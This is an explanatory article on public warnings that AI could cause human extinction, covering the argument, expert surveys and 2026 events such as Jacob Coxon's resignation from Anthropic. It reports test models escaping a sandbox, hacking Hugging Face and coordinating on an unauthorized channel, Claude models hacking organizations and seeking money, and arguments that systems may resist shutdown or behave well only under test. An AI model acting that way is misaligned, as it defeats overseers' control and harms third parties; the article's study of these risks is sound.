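# Public concern about AI catastrophe and the dispute over "doom" rhetoric in industry and politics

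## What extinction warnings claim, and how they reached the public by 2025

An extinction warning is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all or most humans. The warnings concern future systems more than today's chatbots. The people who give them include scientists whose research made the chatbots possible and executives who sell them. For half a century the idea circulated in papers, specialist conferences and a few small institutes. It reached newspapers and governments in 2023, and it was front-page news by September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and issued a warning. Chip makers, investors and the US president have answered that such talk discourages the country from competing in a race it must win against China.

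Opponents call people who give these warnings "doomers," a label most of them reject. Garrison Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovene edition of an article for MIT Technology Review, writes that many would rather call themselves AI safety advocates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, treats both "doomer" and "accelerationist," a label for the other side, as name-calling.

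### The argument

The case for catastrophic risk depends on the claims that AI systems may become more capable than people, that their aims may differ from ours, and that we may then be unable to correct them. Someone who rejects any one of these claims can reject the conclusion.

AI companies are trying to build systems that do mental work better than people do, and nobody has found a reason why machine ability should stop at the human level. A system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such work would be a superintelligence. It might arrive fast, because designing AI is itself mental work. Once AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, each generation could shorten the wait for the next. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and specialists are unsure whether it would lead to runaway progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future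 of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers how likely such feedback was to make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median answer in 2023 fell between 41% and 60%, as it had in 2016 and 2022. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 26.2% of them thought that AI could already speed up its own development in this way. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the possibility that even systems short of human-level intelligence could lead to extinction.

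In this argument, an aim is whatever outcome a system's behavior tends to bring about, so a machine can have aims without having feelings. Developers build a modern AI system by adjusting an enormous number of numerical settings until its outputs score well, rather than by writing its aims line by line, and they then have to infer from its behavior what it has learned to pursue. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, holds that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Alignment is the effort to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. When Grace and colleagues put Russell's argument to researchers, 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. On the whole, respondents did not think it more valuable to work on now than those other problems.

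The argument that an AI with a mistaken aim could cause mass death depends on what safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system will probably achieve more of whatever outcome it pursues by staying in operation and acquiring resources. Such a system could kill people without hating them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once wrote in a blog post that the more likely danger was a machine that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out in the course of doing something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that human bodies consist of useful material, including "conveniently located atoms", and that people need many more resources to live. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes both passages.

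Engineers routinely correct faulty machines with a patch, a recall or an off switch. According to the argument, these remedies fail against a system that can anticipate them. A system cannot reach its aim once its operators have shut it down, so a capable one would have reason to behave well under inspection, copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators to leave it on. In a BBC interview in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, gave examples of what might follow. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he named chaos spread "just by talking to people," engineered viruses and devastating cyberattacks.

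Biologists find the details harder than that list suggests. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that building a working pathogen depends on sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that most attempts would fail. His point weakens the case for one route, but it does less against the general worry that a more capable opponent would find a route its victims did not foresee. A worry that general is harder to test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in the same article that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. Researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether existing systems deceive their overseers or resist shutdown, but they cannot test the final step, extinction, by experiment.

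Another warning describes a slower catastrophe, in which no machine attacks anyone. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call it "gradual disempowerment": people lose influence over the economy, the state and other institutions. Partly for this reason, specialists prefer the term "existential risk," which covers human extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

### Loss of control, misuse and lost jobs

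The warnings described so far concern loss of control, which public debate regularly mixes with fears of misuse and job loss. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user intends harm. For example, a terrorist might use it to design a pathogen, or a government might use it to automate surveillance. Job loss can occur without malfunction or malice if systems work as advertised and employers then hire fewer people. These problems also need different remedies, because perfectly aligning a system with its user's wishes would neither stop a malicious user nor prevent job loss.

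Many researchers concerned about AI worry most about dangers other than loss of control. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in the Cybernews survey, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28.2% named structural effects such as concentrated power and economic upheaval, both ahead of alignment failures. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts each chose their three areas of greatest concern for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks led with 26.8%, followed by centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%.

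Neither question was about extinction, and a horizon of five or ten years favors dangers that people can already see. A researcher can, without contradiction, rank misuse first among AI's harms and still think loss of control is the most likely way for humanity to end. The clearest recent data on the most likely cause of an AI extinction come from language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them what the primary cause would most likely be if AI did bring about extinction or something comparable. Loss of control accounted for 88% of the answers and malicious use for almost none.

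### From specialist papers to a summit, 1965 to 2023

The British mathematician I. J. Good, chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, first presented the idea of an ultraintelligent machine to specialists, at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and a meeting of electrical engineers the following January, according to a note of his that the blog flyingpenguin reproduces in *Good 1964*. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, followed in 1965. Good favored building such a machine, and his opening sentence was "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He wrote that it could design still better machines and would be the last invention humanity had to make, but his warning was that this held only if the machine was "docile enough" to explain how people could control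 it. Bostrom quotes the passage in his book *Superintelligence*, and most later versions of the argument expand on that condition.

For decades few people took up the argument. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) explained that they had surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 because some circles were worried while others ignored the matter or thought it science fiction. Their respondents expected superintelligence within thirty years of machines reaching roughly human ability. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to general readers. Russell presented it to other computer scientists in an essay the same year and in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). They found him harder to dismiss than a philosopher, since many of them had learned the subject from his textbook.

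The first mass petition came a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, signed on March 29, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but training did not stop. The body of the letter does not contain the word "extinction". Its four consecutive questions concern propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace us, and loss of control of civilization, so a reader could sign out of concern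 about any one of these.

At the start of May, Hinton announced that he had left Google "to speak freely on AI risks," as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* puts it. The press now had a founder of the technology who had given up his job over it, which a petition could not provide.

The next text was much shorter, a single sentence released on May 30, 2023, by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to open up discussion. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director,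 told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are."

The signatories mattered more than the wording. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the chief executives of three leading developers, Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed, as did several professors at Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and Ilya Sutskever, a scientist behind OpenAI's GPT models. Meta's leaders did not sign. The March letter had demanded that laboratories stop for a stated period. The one-sentence statement in May demanded nothing of anyone in particular, which is probably why the heads of companies that meant to go on building could sign it. It also left open what a government that believed it should do.

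In November 2023 the British government brought ministers, scientists and company heads to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union acknowledging that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. People who gave such warnings had helped to shape AI policy under President Biden, Lovely writes, but by late 2025 they were on the defensive. That year included both a hostile speech at the Paris AI summit and a campaign to ban superintelligence.

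### p(doom) and the surveys

Public debate often reduces the argument to p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Insurers can calculate the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but there are no known civilizations that built a superintelligence from which to calculate p(doom). The estimate is instead a judgment, expressed as a percentage, about whether the steps of an argument hold. In the BBC interview, Hinton said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," then added that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him.

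Individual estimates of the risk range from almost 0% to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, Bengio at 20%, Amodei at 10% to 25%, and Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, below 0.01%. It lists Hinton at 10% to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) puts his estimate at 50%. The estimates differ partly because some people count only literal extinction while others include permanent disempowerment, and because some assume that governments will intervene while others assume that they will not.

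Surveys at least hold the question constant. The longest series comes from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. The main question is how likely respondents think it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." In 2023, Grace and colleagues also tried two variants on other respondents, one with a 100-year limit and one that specified human inability to control AI as the cause. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarizes the newest round, which came out in September 2026.

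| Answers collected | Outcome to estimate | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2023 | The same | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | Part of a group of 1,489 | 10% | 18.3% |

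Even the newest answers are old by the field's standards, dating from December 2024, well before the events that alarmed the public in 2026. The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 70%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania points out that a quarter of respondents in the latest round said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. He concludes that an outsider can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that experts have not reached one on this question.

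In the table, the 2023 group asked about extinction through loss of control gave a higher median than the group asked about extinction from AI by any route, 10% against 5%. Yet loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be the more probable outcome. Naming a mechanism seems to make the outcome easier to imagine. Wording has a similar but much larger effect on questions about timing. In the latest round, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but gave the same chance to the automation of every occupation only by 2098. A change of wording can easily produce a difference as large as that between 5% and 10%.

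Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to fill it in. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" point of view. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that each respondent was given two of four differently worded questions about such outcomes, and that every version produced a median of 5% or 10%. This answers the charge that one loaded question created the result, but it does not account for people who, like Dietterich, never responded. In the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and analyzed 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies, which train the most capable models, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish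 less at the conferences from which the sample comes.

Smaller surveys from late 2026 suggest the same, though not conclusively. More than four in ten Cybernews respondents gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI this century, and nearly half expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be good. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%, others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group held that nobody knows enough to give a figure. Surveys that require a number tend to miss this last view.

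Members of the public who ask chatbots will find far more agreement than this. The median estimate from the 241 models in Kauk's study was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks these are probably not independent judgments, since 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, polls or forecasts. The clustering around 10% may therefore give people the impression of a human consensus that does not exist.

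### Why experts disagree

Field asked 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics, about the beliefs that might lead someone to a high or low estimate of the risk. Their answers fell into two clusters. In one, AI is a controllable tool. People who expected future systems to have no goals of their own also tended to think that operators can always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent, and sufficiently advanced systems will develop a drive toward self-preservation whether or not anyone wants it. The disagreement therefore starts with whether AI will have its own goals and whether people can correct it, well before anyone estimates a probability. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, found much the same divide in newspaper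 articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and in 57 interviews with AI professionals, where descriptions of AI ranged from a passive tool to a humanlike "digital mind."

The clusters overlap more than the dispute suggests. In Field's sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought such risks were overstated. Only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

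Field suspects that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. In his survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. Of those who knew the literature on scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% believed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already fear a loss of control have more reason to read about it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was also only weakly correlated (−0.23) with the belief that risks are overstated, accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

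Field's own experiment counts against his explanation too. He asked participants for their views before and after they read a short text, which was either one of three warnings about technology, including Russell's, or an ordinary news article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. But reading a single passage is a poor substitute for knowing a literature, and the sample was small, with only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship program that funded the survey.

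## How extinction warnings became front-page news in 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and declared in a public letter that "the world is in peril." He had led the company's Safeguards Research Team since early 2025 and had developed defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He was well placed to describe a specific danger, but he wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises," and Gizmodo traced his footnote on the subject to a book about "CosmoErotic Humanism." Sharma left to take up poetry, and his announcement drew about 1 million views on X.

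Extinction was still an awkward subject in official settings that spring. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its conversion into a for-profit company, and when he told the jury that AI might kill everyone, the judge called a break and instructed him "not to talk about extinction again." *AISN #73*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes the exchange. It also covers a change of mood in Washington, where the worry was hacking. The New York Times reported that the White House had given up its hands-off position on AI because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could speed up complex cyberattacks.

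President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May, and Trump said afterward they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two countries would discuss how to keep the most powerful models from non-state actors, a concern about misuse. He did not think the United States would be having the same talks if China held the lead. More than 60 of Trump's allies also signed a letter asking the government to vet all AI models before release. The Pope then issued an encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, which led the next issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* recounts how the White House used national security powers in June to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide.

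### The Hugging Face break-in and the July letter

On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. For the test, it had removed their safeguards and confined them to a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet connection. The models escaped, broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and then hacked other companies. OpenAI took several days to notice that they had escaped.

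According to early accounts, the models broke in to steal the answers to their test. But METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

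Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that Claude models had hacked three organizations from supposedly sealed environments, starting as early as April. One model had tried to access money without permission. The damage appears to have been limited in all these cases, but people were alarmed that the two companies with perhaps the best knowledge of such systems had failed to contain them and had been slow to find out. The agents' cooperation also surprised people, since a plan to supervise AI systems one at a time does not work well if the systems can organize among themselves.

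The break-in is good evidence for one part of the argument about loss of control. The agents had the ordinary aim of doing well on a test, and it led them to defeat the barriers around them without anyone wanting that result. The break-in is much weaker evidence about extinction. OpenAI had deliberately given these models hacking tasks with their safeguards off, and researchers told Anita Chabria for her Los Angeles Times column *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) that such behavior does not prove consciousness or malice. They attributed it to training that makes models relentless about goals and less careful about rules.

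On July 28, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They warned that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance too fast for anyone to oversee. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, including ways for companies and countries to check that others were complying, but they did not ask for a halt. They argued that without such checks, anyone who slowed down alone would hand the lead to a competitor.

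insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* names Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic among the signatories, with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts the total at more than 1,100, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, at more than 1,300, presumably because people went on signing. By any measure this was a weightier group than one junior researcher. It got much less attention.

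### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told officials at a G20 meeting in North Carolina that some things would go very wrong in cybersecurity unless people acted fast. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution" and that he favored binding rules to slow all AI companies down. On the evening of Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon posted seven messages on X.

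Coxon was a 27-year-old British mathematician with a silver medal from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. He spent most of that time at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic earlier in 2026. In a Wall Street Journal profile, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a former colleague called him a "normal researcher", and a friend recalled trying and failing to persuade him to give up pretraining because of safety concerns.

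In his first message, he announced the resignation and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." In the second, he predicted systems that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. In the third, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded measured in the press admitted their fear in private.

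The rest of the thread contains most of Coxon's reasoning but got less coverage. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives it in full in Turkish. Coxon explained why he thought people who believed this would go on building. He said many at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but felt they had to get there first because they thought no competitor would act responsibly. He called this a hubristic gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal chat system). He was hopeful about coordination because warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements among US companies more practical, but he thought preventing a global race might require a step as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He finished by asking other researchers whether they wanted to keep their heads down.

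In interviews he was more guarded about his employer than the first message suggests. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he feared what pressure to race would bring. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes him calling the word doom "kind of silly," though he told the Wall Street Journal a few days later that on one definition he was "definitely a doomer." His near-term forecast was bleaker than anything in the thread. According to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he said things could be out of control by the end of 2027 under the more aggressive scenarios, which he thought the industry was following.

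Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, another research lead at the company, agreed the same night. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

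People soon confused the two statements. Chabria's column attributes the 10% to Coxon, whose thread contains no probability. Coxon was also writing about a shorter period, to the end of the decade, while Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years. The Next Web points out that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. Nolan finds Hubinger's figure close to the 10% median answer to AI Impacts' question about losing control of AI. But that question had no time limit, so Hubinger's estimate was a good deal more alarming than the similar figures suggest.

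His reply does establish that the person in charge of the problem at a leading company thought it was unsolved. It is less certain how many of his colleagues agree. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside the big companies, accepts in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that a substantial group of staff hold views like Coxon's, but he is unsure whether they are a majority. He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, and he suspects that life inside these companies, where he finds a "religious energy," distorts people's forecasts. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do anytime soon but still found his account plausible and disconcerting. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face,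 said more bluntly that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking your air-conditioning technician about climate change.

### The first weeks

PBS News Hour led with the story the next evening. Within about two days Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, had called the risk "scary as hell." Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development, demanded a ban on superintelligence and arranged for Geoffrey Hinton to brief Congress. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, a close ally of Trump, asked the Speaker of the House to call a special session on AI. In Britain a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries that week to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place, according to Fortune (2026).

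Lichtenberg thinks no earlier warning from inside the industry had drawn such a quick response from both parties. Much of that response was statements, and several of the politicians had long held these positions. The companies responded within the week. Amodei published an essay on pacing and said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Trump rejected the warnings, and China's government called them "fearmongering."

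David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken," according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Delangue's objection to Coxon would not have worked against Robinson, whose job had been to tell the public how safe OpenAI's models were.

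### Why this warning spread

Researchers had been resigning with similar messages for at least two years. One of the best known was Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI and left in May 2024.

| Resignation | Date | Views on X | What the researcher warned of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million | A world "in peril" from several crises at once |
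| Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days, later 171 million | AI that could kill everyone by the end of the decade |

Coxon's post therefore had about 28 times as many views as Leike's and about 170 times as many as Sharma's. X counts repeat views by the same person, so reports that more than 100 million people had read Coxon's post overnight overstate the number of readers. The comparison between posts is fairer because all three counts include repeat views.

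Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* reports that the post drew more than 90 million views in its first 24 hours, over half of its eventual total. Amodei's agreement came several days later, so it can have had little to do with the post's spread, and most of the politicians were reacting to a post that already had a huge audience.

Lambert writes that people had been warning about AI risk for years, but the public wasn't receptive until this summer, after the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's new results in mathematics. This would explain why Coxon's resignation was received differently from that of Sharma, who resigned five months before the break-in. It doesn't easily explain the July letter, a warning from more than a thousand insiders, some of them famous, which was published twelve days after Hugging Face's announcement and didn't set off the same alarm. Perhaps the summer's events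 needed another six weeks to change public opinion, but an explanation that allows for such delays is hard to test.

Others think the replies to the resignation made the warnings front-page news. The blogger paddo notes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that colleagues kept quiet when earlier researchers resigned, whereas this time senior people confirmed the story in public. He borrows the term "preference cascade" from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz for a situation in which many people privately hold a view they think is risky to voice, and once a few speak up, the risk falls for everyone else. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who is hostile to Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found the replies more shocking than the resignation.

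Hubinger and Marks both replied on the first night, early enough to matter. But insiders had publicly endorsed such warnings before. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, and many serving staff signed the July letter. Hubinger added a number that fits in a headline and an admission that his own employer had no plan. Some accounts overstate how many serving colleagues spoke up. Both paddo and Lichtenberg count Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate," as an Anthropic researcher, but according to the Wall Street Journal's profile, he left for METR in late August.

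The public had also grown angrier at the AI industry by September 2026. Lichtenberg argues that Hinton's warning in May 2023 reached people who were still astonished by ChatGPT and had no such anger for it to draw on. Trackers of opinion on data centers, which house the computers AI needs, found a majority against them for the first time in February and March 2026. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter, and opponents held 142 protests in 42 states on July 18. They objected mostly to electricity bills, water use and noise, and did not necessarily think that AI would kill anyone. Still, a person who already distrusts the companies may be quicker to believe an employee who calls them reckless, and to pass his message on.

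Coxon's opponents suspect a publicity campaign. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his thread appeared. Three well-known advocates of AI regulation reposted the thread within 15 minutes, among them Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that day. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire who funds campaigns for AI regulation. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel believed the story at first, but concluded in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was a long-committed believer who had timed his announcement with help from an experienced network.

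Coxon said he had drafted the thread in advance, revised it several times with a friend, hoped it would go a little viral and asked about ten people to share it. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had made the decision alone and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. That is hard to reconcile with his answer on Fox News, where Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties on going public and he said, "Not at all." The news site Pirate Wires later reported that DEY., a communications firm with clients in AI safety, had worked with him on media appearances. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the evidence included an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on September 9. It is unclear from the date whether DEY. got involved before the thread spread or because it had spread.

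This kind of planning probably helped the post through its first hour, but it doesn't explain the size of the response well, because other advocates regularly prepare in similar ways and get much smaller results. Kokotajlo had about 50,000 followers. Lambert, who sees "opportunistic media coordination" and no mass political campaign, thinks nobody involved expected the outcome, including Coxon. Critics have also disputed how long Coxon was at Anthropic. He told Axios four months, while Townhall says less than two, citing a journalist who relied partly on a conference photograph from July. Either is short, but Coxon could have learned most of what he described in the thread while he was at OpenAI.

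Most of these accounts pass over how the warnings were worded. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the sentence he quotes from it is about a company's priorities, and Sharma's letter covered a much wider range of concerns. Coxon wrote that a product might kill the reader, gave a date, and claimed that its makers thought so too. The signatories in July had described a similar danger in policy language, asking for "technical and governance tools", and few people would share a request like that with a friend. Plain wording cannot be the whole explanation, since the 2023 statement was also short and used the word "extinction". Unlike Coxon's post, though, that statement did not say who was responsible or give a date.

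Luck may have mattered as much as any of this. Lichtenberg draws on the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind. When someone voices a fear in public, others recall it more easily, find it more plausible and repeat it, which has the same effect on the next group. Some people join in because they are persuaded and others because silence starts to look bad. In the related "information cascade," latecomers reasonably set aside their own judgment and copy the crowd because its combined opinion looks better informed. Researchers find that trivial events often start these cascades, such as the order in which an algorithm happens to show people posts.

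Kuran and Sunstein's mechanism explains the behavior of the politicians and the millions of reposters better than that of Hubinger and Marks, who work on these systems and were hardly copying a crowd. It also fits almost any message that has already spread, and nobody used it to predict that this one would. It is mainly useful as a caution against treating the view count as evidence. Because the mechanism can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, the view count is no reason to believe Coxon over Sharma or Hinton, and the publicity is no reason to disbelieve him. Townhall lists his connections but concedes that none of them necessarily disproves what he claimed.

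## The case for warning the public and halting development

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks agreed with Jacob Coxon about the danger and stayed at Anthropic. Others who accept the danger want everyone to stop building more powerful AI and want the public to know why. The bluntest are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long studied how to control superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025.

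### From extinction to a treaty

A week after Coxon resigned, Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, restated the book's claim: if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. Many people who warn of extinction regard it as a possibility to guard against. Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as what will happen by default. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*

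According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book compares AI training with evolution to show how a system can end up with aims its developers did not intend. Natural selection favored people who enjoyed sweet food because it contained energy. Once people had more control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. A system that learns from human approval might likewise, given enough power, find a way to satisfy its drives that has nothing to do with human welfare.

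Testing offers limited reassurance, since a system may behave well only while being tested. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio compares current methods to rewarding drivers for arriving early and then putting speed detectors along the highway. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down there. MIRI argues that people do not understand current systems well enough to control them completely, let alone the far more powerful ones that companies expect to build.

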